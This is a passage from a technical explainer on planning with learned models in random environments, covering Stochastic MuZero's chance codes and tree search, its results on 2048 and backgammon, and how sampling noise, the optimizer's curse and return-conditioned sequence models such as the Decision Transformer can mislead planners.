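| 80–95% | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 95% or more | 22 | 10 | 21 | 19 |

When the goal was mostly hidden, sampling alone barely helped, and most of the improvement came from adding the bonus. Sampling without the bonus helped most when the goal was in plain view, so uncertainty about the goal's location can't explain that gain. Flow matching may have produced a more accurate predictor in these kitchens. The hidden-goal result rests on six episodes, but it suggests that a planner has to use the spread of its samples, not just their average, to benefit from a model that represents what the agent cannot see.

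## How does Stochastic MuZero learn chance events and plan with them?

Stochastic MuZero represents each chance event by one of 32 codes. It learns how likely each code is after each action, then searches a tree with branches for both actions and codes. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as an extension of DeepMind's MuZero, whose model predicts a single future for each sequence of actions.

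### MuZero's single future

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave MuZero's model three functions, all of them neural networks:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k), \qquad s^{k+1}, r^{k+1} = g(s^k, a^k)$$

The representation function $h$ turns the observations so far into a latent state. The prediction function $f$ takes a latent state and returns a value and a policy. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and the reward. The superscripts count imagined steps, so $s^3$ is the latent state after three actions.

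MuZero's training runs its model alongside a recorded stretch of play. At each step, the model has to predict the reward the agent received, the sum of the rewards that followed, and the result of the search the agent ran at that point (DeepMind, 2020). Because the model is value-equivalent, training doesn't compare its latent states with real boards or screens.

The puzzle game 2048 shows what this model lacks. Under the rules in Guei's *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022), the player slides all the numbered tiles on a 16-cell grid in one direction. Two equal tiles that collide merge into a tile with their sum, and the player scores that sum. After every slide, a new tile appears in a random empty cell, a 2 with probability 0.9 or a 4 with probability 0.1.

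For a given board and slide, MuZero's dynamics function returns the same latent state wherever the new tile lands. The value at that latent state can still be right on average. But the latent state has only one policy, so the search has to plan the next slide without knowing where the tile is, and it misses whatever the player gains by reacting to the tile's position.

### Two earlier ways to add chance

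Thomas Willkens and Jordan Pollack proposed Nondeterministic MuZero, which treats chance as an additional player. The network learns to predict this player's moves much as it learns a policy for the other players. This suits games with dice, because the game record shows each roll. In most other environments, nobody has a list of the possible chance events, and the agent sees only their effects.

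*Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (2021) learns the list of chance events from data. An autoencoder compresses the effect of each action into a discrete code, and a prior learns to predict the codes, much as in DreamerV2. A variant of Monte Carlo tree search then plans over both the agent's actions and the codes. Other versions plan over codes alone, or over codes that each cover several steps.

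One of its experiments uses a version of chess in which the opponent is part of the environment. The agent plays a move and next sees the board after the opponent's reply, so the game looks random even though its rules contain no chance. A deterministic model has to represent all the possible replies with one latent state. In this setting, the planner with codes significantly outperformed an offline MuZero, which learns from a fixed set of games. The planner also worked in DeepMind Lab, a first-person 3D environment.

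Treating an opponent as chance can make the planner too optimistic. If 90% of the opponents in the data overlooked a certain threat, the model learns that the threat works 90% of the time, and the planner uses that estimate even against an opponent who would see the threat. Standard two-player search is more cautious because it assumes that the opponent looks for the best reply.

Antonoglou and colleagues raised a different objection, that learning a model separately from its use in planning causes problems in complex environments. An autoencoder has to encode whatever helps it reconstruct the next observation, whether or not that matters for the agent's choices. Stochastic MuZero has no reconstruction loss, and it learns its codes through the same predictions of reward, value and policy that train the rest of the model.

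### Afterstates and chance codes

Stochastic MuZero splits each environment step in two at the afterstate, which the current state and action fully determine. Everything random happens between the afterstate and the next state. In 2048, the afterstate is the board after the slide and before the new tile appears. In backgammon, it is the board after one player has moved and before the other rolls the dice.

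Afterstates are much older than MuZero, and strong 2048 programs had long learned their values. A program that knows the rules can compute the board after each of the four slides, add the points for the slide to the value of the resulting afterstate, and choose the slide with the highest total. It needs no model of the random new tiles, because the afterstate's value already averages over them.

Stochastic MuZero learns all of this without the rules, using five functions.

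| Function | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation $h$ | observations so far | latent state $s^0$ |
| Prediction $f$ | latent state $s^k$ | policy $p^k$ and value $v^k$ |
| Afterstate dynamics $\varphi$ | latent state $s^k$ and action $a^k$ | latent afterstate $as^k$ |
| Afterstate prediction $\psi$ | latent afterstate $as^k$ | value $Q^k$ and a probability for each code, $\sigma^k$ |
| Dynamics $g$ | latent afterstate $as^k$ and code $c^{k+1}$ | next latent state $s^{k+1}$ and reward $r^{k+1}$ |

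A sixth network, the encoder, works only during training. It reads the next real observation, outputs 32 numbers, and rounds them to the nearest one-hot vector. The squared distance from the output $x$ to the vector with its 1 in position $i$ is

$$\|x\|^2 + 1 - 2x_i$$

so the nearest vector is simply the one whose 1 is at the largest entry. With three codes instead of 32, an output of (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) becomes (0, 1, 0).

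Stochastic MuZero learns its chance codes with a variant of the vector-quantized autoencoder (VQ-VAE). It keeps the code vectors fixed instead of learning them, and it has no decoder to reconstruct the input. The dynamics function takes the decoder's place, because it receives the code and has to produce a latent state that yields the right value and policy. If the best next move in 2048 depends on whether a new tile appears in the corner or the middle, the model predicts better when the encoder gives the two cases different codes.

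Thirty-two codes are enough for 2048 and backgammon. In 2048, at most 15 cells are empty after a slide, and each can receive a 2 or a 4, so there are at most 30 outcomes. Backgammon has 21 distinct rolls of two dice. If the chance event were a draw from 52 equally likely cards, some cards would have to share a code, and the model would blend them just as MuZero blends all outcomes. This blending does little harm if cards with the same code lead to similar values and the same best action.

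### One pass of training

The agent first plays games and stores each observation, action and reward, and how many times the search visited each action. *Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero* (2022), which Schrittwieser posted on GitHub, then trains the model on random five-step stretches of this record, each starting at some time $t$.

The representation function turns the observation at time $t$ into $s^0$, and the prediction function returns $p^0$ and $v^0$. The policy loss moves $p^0$ towards $\pi_t$, the share of search visits each action received. The value loss moves $v^0$ towards a target $z_t$ for the return. In backgammon, the target is the final result of the game. In 2048, it combines the rewards of up to ten later steps with estimates of the return after those steps.

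Each of the five steps then proceeds as follows.

1. The afterstate dynamics function combines the latent state with the action that the agent really took, which gives the latent afterstate $as^k$.
2. The afterstate prediction function returns $Q^k$ and $\sigma^k$. An afterstate value loss moves $Q^k$ towards $z_{t+k}$, the target for the state in which the agent chose the action. Since the afterstate already contains the action, $Q^k$ learns to estimate an action value.
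3. The encoder reads the next real observation and returns the code $c_{t+k+1}$. A chance loss moves $\sigma^k$ towards this code, and a commitment loss moves the encoder's raw output closer to the one-hot vector it was rounded to.
4. The dynamics function takes the afterstate and the code and returns the next latent state and a reward. A reward loss compares this reward with the real one, $u_{t+k+1}$.
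5. The prediction function returns a policy and a value for the new latent state, and the policy and value losses apply again.

The total for $K$ steps is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left[\ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) + \ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k)\right] + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k)$$
$$+ \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\ell^Q(z_{t+k}, Q^k) + \ell^\sigma(c_{t+k+1}, \sigma^k) + \beta\,\|c_{t+k+1} - c^e_{t+k+1}\|^2\right]$$

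where $c^e$ is the encoder's output before rounding and $\beta$ sets the weight of the commitment loss. The first line is MuZero's own loss. The second is the addition, which Schrittwieser (2022), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, calls the chance loss as a whole. With $K = 5$ there are 32 terms, 17 from the first line and 15 from the second. For the output (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the commitment term is $0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.14$ times $\beta$.

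The loss $\ell^\sigma$ is $-\ln \sigma^k(c)$, the same likelihood loss that trained a network to predict the right frequencies for the ball machine. If only one cell is empty, and the encoder uses one code for a new 2 and another for a new 4, the network learns to predict these codes from the afterstate with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

Like DreamerV2, Stochastic MuZero uses the straight-through estimator in training to pass gradients back through the rounding, so the reward, value and policy losses can change the encoder's codes.

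The code in steps 3 and 4 needs to come from the real observation. If the model drew its own code during training, it would sometimes draw the code for a 4 when a 2 had appeared, and would learn false transitions, as in Talvitie's coin example.

### One simulation of the search

Before each real move, the representation function encodes the current observation, and the prediction function returns a policy and a value for the root of the tree. The agent sets the probability of illegal moves to zero only at the root, where the environment can list the legal moves. It then adds random noise to the policy so that the search also tries moves that the policy rates as unlikely. The search runs 100 simulations per move in 2048 and 1,600 in backgammon.

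The tree alternates between decision nodes, which hold latent states, and chance nodes, which hold afterstates. At a decision node with $N$ visits, the simulation takes the action with the highest score:

$$\bar q(a) + p(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}\left[1.25 + \ln\frac{N + 19653}{19652}\right]$$

Here $n(a)$ is the number of earlier visits to the action, $p(a)$ is its probability under the network's policy, and $\bar q(a)$ is its average result so far, rescaled so that the lowest and highest averages in the tree become 0 and 1. The bracket is close to 1.25 in small searches. Suppose that a node has 10 visits, and that "up" has $p = 0.6$, five visits and a rescaled average of 0.8, while "left" has $p = 0.3$, four visits and a rescaled average of 0.9. The scores are 1.20 and 1.14, so the simulation takes "up", although "left" has the higher average. If the averages stay the same, the next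 visit also goes to "up", and the one after that goes to "left".

At a chance node there is no score. The simulation draws a code at random with the probabilities in $\sigma$ and follows its branch.

The simulation continues until it reaches a node the network has not evaluated. If that node follows an action, the afterstate functions compute it and return $Q$ and $\sigma$. If it follows a code, the dynamics and prediction functions compute it and return a reward, a value and a policy. Each simulation evaluates one new node, and looking one real step further ahead takes two new nodes, one after an action and one after a code.

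*Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Stochastic Perfect-Information* (2026) describes this way of growing the tree, which treats decision and chance nodes alike. It also describes an alternative that fully expands each chance node as soon as it reaches it and never evaluates chance nodes directly. In backgammon, full expansion adds 21 positions at a time. Drawing codes focuses the search on likely outcomes but adds some noise to the averages.

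Stochastic MuZero has learned a distribution model over codes, since $\sigma$ gives the probability of every code. The search draws one code per visit, so it uses $\sigma$ as a sample model.

### Averaging the results in 2048

After evaluating a node, the search passes the result back up the path to the root. At each node, it adds the result to a running sum and adds one to the visit count. It then multiplies the result by the discount factor and adds any reward for reaching that node before moving up to the parent. In a two-player game, the result also changes sign between the players. A node's value is its sum divided by its visit count.

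Consider this full board in 2048, with 2 of the 4 slides the player can make:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 16 & 2 & 64 & 4 \\ 2 & 8 & 128 & 4 \\ 8 & 64 & 16 & 16 \\ 4 & 8 & 2 & 32 \end{bmatrix}$$

Sliding up merges the two 4s in the last column for 8 points and empties the bottom right cell. If a 2 appears there, it can merge with the 2 beside it. If a 4 appears, the game is over because the board is full and no two neighbours are equal. Sliding left merges the two 16s and leaves the pair of 4s where it was, so the game goes on whichever tile appears.

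Suppose the position after sliding up is worth 2,000 points with a new 2 and nothing with a new 4, and that sliding left is worth 1,900 in total. Without discounting, sliding up is worth

$$8 + 0.9 \times 2000 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1808$$

so the player should slide left. The table follows the search's estimate for sliding up, with draws in the expected proportions. For simplicity, every visit that draws a 2 returns the same value. In a real search, later visits go deeper and refine it.

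| Visit | Code drawn | Result | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none, the network estimates $Q$ | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 2 | new 2 | 8 + 2,000 | 1,854 |
| 3 | new 2 | 8 + 2,000 | 1,905 |
| 4 to 10 | new 2 each time | 8 + 2,000 | 1,977 |
| 11 | new 4 | 8 + 0 | 1,798 |

From the third visit to the tenth, sliding up looks better than sliding left. Drawing a single 4 corrects this, but there is a 35% chance of no 4 in ten draws. The result of one draw has a standard deviation of 600, so it takes about 43 draws to bring the typical error of the average down to 92, the true gap between the two moves. The search has only 100 simulations, which must also cover the other moves and later turns.

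Expectimax search, which many 2048 programs use, avoids the noise. It uses the game's rules to evaluate the board for every possible new tile, then weights the results by their true probabilities. Here it would get 1,808 from two evaluations. On a nearly empty board it would need up to 30 evaluations for each slide, and that number multiplies with every further turn.

More simulations cannot correct a wrong $\sigma$. If the network had learned a probability of 0.95 for the new 2, the average would approach 1,908, and the search would choose the losing slide. It would start making this mistake once the learned probability was just above 0.946.

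### Results on 2048

Antonoglou and colleagues compared Stochastic MuZero with MuZero and with AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind system that searches with the game's true rules and probabilities. According to Schrittwieser's post, Stochastic MuZero strongly outperformed MuZero. Synced's *DeepMind & UCL's Stochastic MuZero Achieves SOTA Results in Complex Stochastic Environments* (2022) describes its performance as similar to or better than AlphaZero's. The comparison with AlphaZero is more informative because it suggests that the agent lost little or no performance by having to learn the probabilities in 2048.

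Guei's doctoral dissertation puts Stochastic MuZero's average score in 2048 at about 510,000 after training on around $10^{11}$ states, and at about 250,000 after a tenth as many. The table compares these results with others from the dissertation.

| Program | Has the rules | Training states | Search in testing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic MuZero | no | $10^{10}$ | about 100 simulations | about 250,000 |
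| Stochastic MuZero | no | $10^{11}$ | about 100 simulations | about 510,000 |
| Convolutional network | yes | $7 \times 10^8$ | expectimax, two turns | 367,024 |
| Guei's lookup tables | yes | over $10^{12}$ | expectimax | 625,377 |

The last program looks up a learned weight for each of many patterns of cells and adds the weights. Its value function is therefore linear in a set of yes-or-no features, about 134 million of them for eight tables of six cells each. Schrittwieser writes in his post that Stochastic MuZero outperformed earlier agents that relied on a simulator, but Guei's later program, which had the rules and far more training data, scored about a fifth higher than Stochastic MuZero. Guei attributes the difference partly to the number of training states and partly to exploration, since the lookup tables start with values that are far too high, which pushes the program towards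 positions it has rarely seen.

*LightZero* (2023), a benchmark for agents that use tree search, independently tested Stochastic MuZero and MuZero on 2048 at two levels of randomness. Stochastic MuZero was only marginally better, a much smaller advantage than in DeepMind's result, and its performance began to suffer as the randomness increased. The amount of training may explain part of the difference between the two results. Stochastic MuZero has more to learn than MuZero, because it must find a code for each event and its probability before chance nodes can help the search. Guei's two figures show how much its score depends on the length of training.

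### Backgammon, Go and the learned distributions

Antonoglou and colleagues compared Stochastic MuZero in backgammon with GNUbg, a strong open-source program, at its Grandmaster setting. GNUbg looks three moves ahead using the true dice probabilities. With about 20 legal moves per roll and 21 distinct rolls, that comes to $20 \times 21 \times 20 \times 21 \times 20$, or about 3.5 million positions per decision. Schrittwieser reports that Stochastic MuZero outperformed GNUbg with a much smaller search and kept getting stronger as the number of simulations increased. Stochastic MuZero used 1,600 simulations per move in self-play.

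The gain from more simulations is good evidence that the learned model is accurate, since deeper search with a poor model tends to stop improving play or make it worse. The gap in the number of positions overstates the difference in computation, because GNUbg evaluates each position with a much smaller network. The games were single games without the doubling cube, which players use to raise the stakes, so the result does not cover all the decisions of match play.

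Stochastic MuZero performed as well as MuZero in Go, which has no chance events. Schrittwieser also found that the learned probability at an afterstate was all on one code in Go and spread over 21 codes in backgammon.

In Go, the afterstate determines the next observation and therefore the code, so an accurate model has to produce a single code for each afterstate, whatever codes the encoder chooses. Backgammon is a harder test because the encoder has to learn from the boards and dice it observes that there are 21 different rolls, with no built-in knowledge of dice.

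A model can have the right number of outcomes but the wrong probabilities for them. A double such as 3-3 has a probability of 1/36, while a mixed roll such as 3-1 has a probability of 1/18 because the dice can produce it in two ways. A model that gave all 21 rolls equal probability would generate doubles 29% of the time instead of 17%.

*NashDreamer* (2026), which applies a learned model to games with hidden information, uses two measurements that would reveal such an error. It decodes each of the model's codes at a chance node and matches it to the nearest real outcome, if one is close enough. The first measurement, the unmatched mass, is the total probability of the codes that match no real outcome. The second is the sum, over all real outcomes, of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. For the model with equal rolls, the unmatched mass is 0 and the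 sum of differences is 0.24. A model that generated impossible rolls would have a high unmatched mass. Stochastic MuZero has no decoder, so running this test on it would require training one or matching codes to outcomes through the encoder.

The published settings also include Leduc poker, a small card game in which each player has a hidden card. From one player's point of view, the opponent's hidden card and replies are chance events, so the codes have to represent them too. If the opponent is too predictable during training, the agent learns to beat only that opponent. In 90% of cases, therefore, a player follows a network that imitates an average of its own past play, and in the other 10% it searches for the best response.

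### Learning with fewer simulations

Running a hundred simulations per move makes self-play slow, since each one calls the network. But MuZero's training target, the share of visits each action receives, is poor when the search is short. With two simulations and four possible slides, the target may be (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) even if one of the two visited slides turned out to be terrible. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues point out in *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (2022) that learning from visit counts may fail to improve the policy even when the search evaluates the visited actions correctly.

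Gumbel MuZero changes how the search selects actions at the root. It adds a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each action's score under the policy (its logit) and keeps the $m$ actions with the highest totals. This samples $m$ actions from the policy without replacement. If there are more simulations than candidates, the search divides the simulations into rounds and drops the weaker half of the candidates after each round, a procedure called sequential halving. The agent plays the last remaining action.

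The training target also changes to the policy that results from adding a rescaled value to each action's logit. Unvisited actions get the root's value. Suppose the policy gives four slides equal probability, the two visited slides have rescaled values of 0.2 and 1.2, and the root's is 0.7. The target is then 14% and 39% for the visited slides and 23.5% for each of the others. The better visited slide gains probability, the worse one loses it, and the other two are not penalized for being unvisited.

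Guei and colleagues combined this with Stochastic MuZero's five functions and tested the result on 2048. With 2, 3 or 4 simulations per move in training, the combined algorithm learned well, while ordinary Stochastic MuZero did not learn. Stochastic MuZero started to learn at 16 simulations, and at 50 the two performed about equally. The best version trained on $10^{10}$ states with three simulations per move. It averaged 359,721 points with three simulations per move in testing and 394,645 with 50. Stochastic MuZero, trained on the same number of states with 100 simulations per move, scored about 250,000.

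The combined algorithm did worse when it trained with 16 or 50 simulations than with 2, 3 or 4. This surprised Guei, who suspects the randomness of 2048 but leaves the question open. One possible explanation is that sampled codes add noise to the training target. If there are as many simulations as candidates, and the algorithm adds nodes as Stochastic MuZero does, each candidate gets one visit, which ends at its afterstate. The search then draws no codes, and the only evidence about each slide is the network's estimate $Q$, which training has already averaged over many real tiles. With 16 simulations, the search draws a few codes per slide, which makes each slide's average noisy. In the example of the full board, three to ten visits without a 4 were enough to make the wrong slide look better. Fifty simulations still leave a lot of noise, so this explanation fits the results, but Guei did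 not test it.

In the later test, searching with 50 simulations raised the score by about 10%. So the model was good enough for a longer search to improve the agent's play, even though longer searches during training did not help it learn.

*Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses Stochastic Gumbel AlphaZero, a close relative of Stochastic MuZero with the same alternating tree. In Tetris Block Puzzle, the player places blocks on an 8 × 8 grid and scores a point for each completed line, which then disappears. Under the classic rules, the player holds three blocks, chooses one to place, and receives a random replacement. The researchers trained agents for 500 iterations on four consumer graphics cards and capped the score at 6,750, since a strong agent could otherwise play forever.

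| Blocks held | Average reward at the end of training | Iterations until the agent consistently reached the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | never |
| 2 | 4,126 | 160 |
| 3 | 6,544 | 61 |

Holding more blocks gives the player more ways to respond to chance. With one block, the player has to place whatever arrives. With three, the player can save a bad draw for later and use another block, so each random event matters less. Wang and colleagues found that showing upcoming blocks in advance also raised the reward, but by less than holding more blocks did. With a preview, the chance event happens before the player's decision, although each block appears just as often.

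Adding larger blocks of five squares made the game harder. The T-shaped one slowed learning the most, and when two of the larger shapes were added and the player held two blocks with no preview, no agent converged. Wang and colleagues used the same algorithm for every agent because they wanted to measure the difficulty of the rules. Their results show that an agent that searches over chance nodes can nearly master a puzzle with random events on modest hardware, but not how much worse an agent without chance nodes would have done.

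## How can a sample model mislead a planner?

Even if a sample model has exactly the right frequencies, the planner sees only a limited number of draws from it. If an action's outcomes have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average of $N$ independent samples has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many samples. Rare disasters need the most samples. In the earlier example, the robot fell on 1% of trips along the cliff, so the shortcut was worth −0.1 on average, while the longer road was worth 9. The value of a single shortcut trip has a standard deviation of about 100, so an average over 100 trips has a standard error of about 10. In 37% of cases, none of the 100 simulated trips includes a fall, so the planner values the shortcut at 10 and takes it. With 1,000 trips, the simulation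 misses every fall in only about one in 23,000 decisions.

### The best of several noisy estimates

Noise does not cancel out when a planner compares actions. The planner takes the action with the highest estimate, and lucky samples make an estimate more likely to be the highest. Suppose three actions each pay 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the planner draws one sample of each. Its highest sample is −1 only if all three are, which happens one time in eight. Its estimate for the action it picks therefore averages

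$$\tfrac{7}{8} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{8} \times (-1) = 0.75$$

although every action is worth 0 and each estimate on its own is right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same bias in business decisions, where analysts rank projects by uncertain estimates of their value. If the errors are normally distributed and the actions equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard errors on average for three actions, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred.

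This bias leads to bad choices when some actions are noisier than others. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and ten gambles each have a mean reward of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. With 25 samples of each gamble, the standard error is 2, and at least one gamble has a sample mean above 1 more than 97% of the time. With 625 samples each, this happens 6% of the time. Drawing fresh samples for the action that looks best gives an unbiased estimate of its value, because those samples were not used to select it.

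A planner that looks several steps ahead takes a maximum at every step, so the bias builds up. Averaging over many next states doesn't remove it, because the estimated value of every next state is too high. If each step adds an excess of 1, the discounted total over ten steps with $\gamma = 0.9$ is about 6.5.

### How chance multiplies a search tree

If there are $k$ actions and each has $C$ possible outcomes, a search tree of depth $H$ has $(kC)^H$ paths. With two actions and 50 outcomes per action, a tree of depth three has a million paths. If the planner samples only three outcomes per action, the tree has 216.

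Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, proved that a sampled tree can be enough. From the current state, their planner calls the model $C$ times for each action. It estimates the value of each sampled next state $s'_i$ in the same way, with one step fewer to go, and then averages:

$$\hat q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C} \max_{a'} \hat q_{h-1}(s'_i, a')$$

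With no steps left, the estimate is 0. The agent takes the best action at the root and builds a new tree from the state it reaches. The $C$ and $H$ needed for a given accuracy don't depend on the number of states. A few samples can give a good estimate of the average value of the next states even though they are too few to describe the full distribution over those states.

The theorem's numbers are far too large for practical use. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, no policy can earn more than 10. To guarantee a result within 1 of the best, the formulas require 79 levels and about 55 billion samples per action at every node. Kearns and colleagues also show that any planner that can only query a model and has to work in every environment needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. Their proof uses a binary tree with a single reward at a random leaf,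 so the planner has to search through something like $2^H$ leaves to find it. This environment is deterministic, so the long horizon alone causes the difficulty.

Several shortcuts reduce the method's computation. Discounting makes errors deep in the tree matter less, so the planner can draw $\gamma^{2i}C$ samples at depth $i$, which reduces the total computation to about its square root. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it draws 12% as many samples at depth 10 as at the root. The planner can also merge identical states at the same depth, and replace the zeros at the leaves with estimates from a value function, as Stochastic MuZero does.

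### Testing every policy on the same luck

A sample model in a computer is random only because it uses numbers from a random number generator. *PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013) makes those numbers an explicit input, so that the next state is a fixed function $g(s, a, p)$ of the state, the action and a random number $p$ between 0 and 1. The rule for sampling the ball machine's throws is one such function.

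Their planner draws $m$ scenarios in advance, each consisting of a start state and a list of random numbers, and runs every candidate policy through the same scenarios. The estimated value of a policy is

$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{t=0}^{H}\gamma^t\, r\big(s_t^{(i)}\big)$$

where $s_t^{(i)}$ is the state that the policy reaches at step $t$ of scenario $i$. The result is the same every time the planner evaluates a given policy, so it can use any standard optimization method, including gradient ascent if the functions are smooth.

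Sharing random numbers also makes comparisons more accurate. Suppose wind shifts the scores of two steering policies by the same random amount, with a standard deviation of 10, and the first policy always scores 1 higher in the same wind. If the planner simulates each policy 25 times with independent wind, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 2.8, so the planner prefers the wrong policy 36% of the time. If both policies face the same wind, the difference is exactly 1 in every run. The benefit is smaller when the same random number affects the two policies in unrelated ways.

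A planner with many candidate policies may find one that happens to suit its particular scenarios. For a finite set of actions, Ng and Jordan prove that the number of scenarios needed to prevent this grows only polynomially with the complexity of the set of policies and with the effective horizon. The policies must also choose their actions without access to the random numbers, since otherwise they could gamble only when they were going to win.

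### Luck mistaken for choice

Some planners in effect choose the random numbers themselves. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, give an example with two actions. One pays 100 with a probability of 1% and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 1 on average. The other always pays 10. Let $z$ be the outcome of chance and $R(a,z)$ the resulting return. The planner should compute the expression on the left, but a planner that samples whole futures, picks the best one and carries out its actions computes the one on the right:

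$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_z[R(a,z)] = 10 \qquad\qquad \max_{a,\,z} R(a,z) = 100$$

The planner on the right chooses the gamble whenever its samples include a win. This happens 10% of the time with ten samples, 63% with a hundred and 99% with five hundred, so more samples make the planner worse. A planner that averages a hundred samples prefers the gamble only if more than ten of them are wins, which almost never happens.

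A search over chance codes makes the same mistake if it picks the codes with the highest values, so Stochastic MuZero samples them according to their probabilities. Methods that treat planning as text generation can make it too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the Trajectory Transformer (2021), which represents states, actions and rewards as one long sequence of symbols. It plans by beam search, which extends several sequences at once and keeps those with the best scores. If the score is the predicted reward, the search will keep a sequence with a lucky state as readily as one with a good action.

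### Asking a sequence model for a high return

The Decision Transformer, also from 2021, has no search at all. It learns to predict the action in a recorded episode from the history so far and the return that followed. To use it, a person asks for a high return, and the model outputs the actions that usually preceded one. With a single decision, Bayes' rule gives the result:

$$\Pr(a\,|\,R) = \frac{\Pr(a)\Pr(R\,|\,a)}{\sum_{a'}\Pr(a')\Pr(R\,|\,a')}$$

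Here $\Pr(a)$ is how often the action appears in the data, regardless of how good it is. Yang and colleagues give the example of a slot machine with two arms. The good arm pays 1 with 90% probability, but the agent that gathered the data pulled it only 10% of the time. The bad arm pays 1 with 10% probability, and the agent pulled it 90% of the time. Each arm therefore accounts for half of the wins. A model conditioned on a reward of 1 pulls each arm half the time and earns 0.5 on average, while always pulling the good arm would earn 0.9.

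Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested this on three tasks. In the simplest, the data come from an agent that chose each of three actions equally often. The first action always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third also loses on average but never gives exactly 1. Two thirds of the episodes with a return of 1 therefore contain the first action, and one third contain the second. A model conditioned on a return of 1 copies these proportions, so its average return is $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times (-2.5) = -0.17$. More data can't help, because the proportions stay the same.

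The second task is the board game Connect Four. The opponent plays perfectly, except that 20% of the time it fails to put a piece in the rightmost column when it should. Half the data come from a nearly optimal player and half from a player that always drops its pieces in that column, relying on the opponent not to block. The third task is a shortened version of 2048, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile and nothing otherwise.

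The table gives the best average return of each method over three training runs. The maximum is 1 on every task. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is a value-based method for fixed datasets. ESPER is the fix that Paster and colleagues propose.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Shortened 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

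The paper gives two different figures for the Decision Transformer's best return on Connect Four, and the lower one, in its text, is no more than 0.2. The higher figure is plausible. If the nearly optimal player always won and the other player won one game in five, a sixth of the wins in the data would come from the bad strategy, and an agent that copied the winners would average about 0.73. But a simpler network that Paster and colleagues trained in the same way scored only 0.24. ESPER scored higher than both figures. On 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with all five million steps of data than with 5% of them.

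CQL doesn't make the gambling mistake because it learns from the Bellman equation, which averages over next states. The Decision Transformer does well on many standard benchmarks, but Paster and colleagues point out that most of these are deterministic or nearly so. According to the economics survey, David Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved that asking for a return recovers the best policy only under stricter conditions than dynamic programming needs, including nearly deterministic dynamics.

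### Taking the luck out of the request

ESPER replaces the return of each episode with the average return of similar behaviour. One network sorts episodes into clusters. It is trained to choose clusters that help a second network predict the agent's actions but don't help a third network predict the next state. The clusters therefore reflect the agent's behaviour rather than chance. ESPER then labels every episode with the average return of its cluster and trains a Decision Transformer on these labels. In the gambling task, episodes with the sure action get the label 1 and those with the gamble get −2.5, so asking for a return of 1 produces only the sure action.

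Yang and colleagues found an error in the original proof that ESPER works. Paster and colleagues corrected it by adding two conditions. The policy must remember the whole episode, and the clusters must give no information about the next state beyond what that history gives. They report that policies without memory still work well in practice. Yang and colleagues also object that ESPER doesn't account for random rewards, and that two very different behaviours can have the same average return. If going left around an obstacle is as good as going right, a policy asked for that return may mix the two.

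Their own method, Dichotomy of Control, gives the policy a learned code $z$ for the future instead of a return. It requires the code to have no mutual information with the next reward or state, once the history and the action are known:

$$\mathrm{MI}(r_t;\, z \,|\, \tau, s_t, a_t) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{MI}(s_{t+1};\, z \,|\, \tau, s_t, a_t) = 0$$

where $\tau$ is the history before step $t$. To act, the agent samples many codes, estimates the average return for each and follows the best. Taking the maximum is safe here because the codes describe only things that the agent controls. Yang and colleagues prove that, with perfect training, the predicted return for a code equals the return the agent will get on average.

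An ordinary penalty on the information in the code, like the KL term in latent-variable models, treats actions and luck alike, so a penalty strong enough to remove luck also removes information about the agent's behaviour. In the tests, Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible result on the slot machine at every setting. On FrozenLake, a grid in which the agent often slips sideways, it did about as well as the Decision Transformer when the data came from a good policy, and clearly better when they came from a poor one. However, unlike value-based methods, it can't combine the good parts of different episodes.

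### Plausible outcomes at the wrong rates

More samples cannot correct a model with the wrong frequencies, as the wrongly learned tile probability in 2048 showed. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, write the expected error after $N$ independent samples as

$$\mathcal{E}(N) = \Delta + O(N^{-1/2})$$

Increasing $N$ reduces the second term, which is sampling noise, but not $\Delta$, the distance between the model's distribution and the true one. If a model of the cliff path generates falls 0.05% of the time instead of 1%, almost every simulated trip looks realistic, but the planner values the shortcut at 9.5 and takes it however many trips it simulates. A planner that compares many actions is also likely to find those for which the model's frequencies are too favourable.

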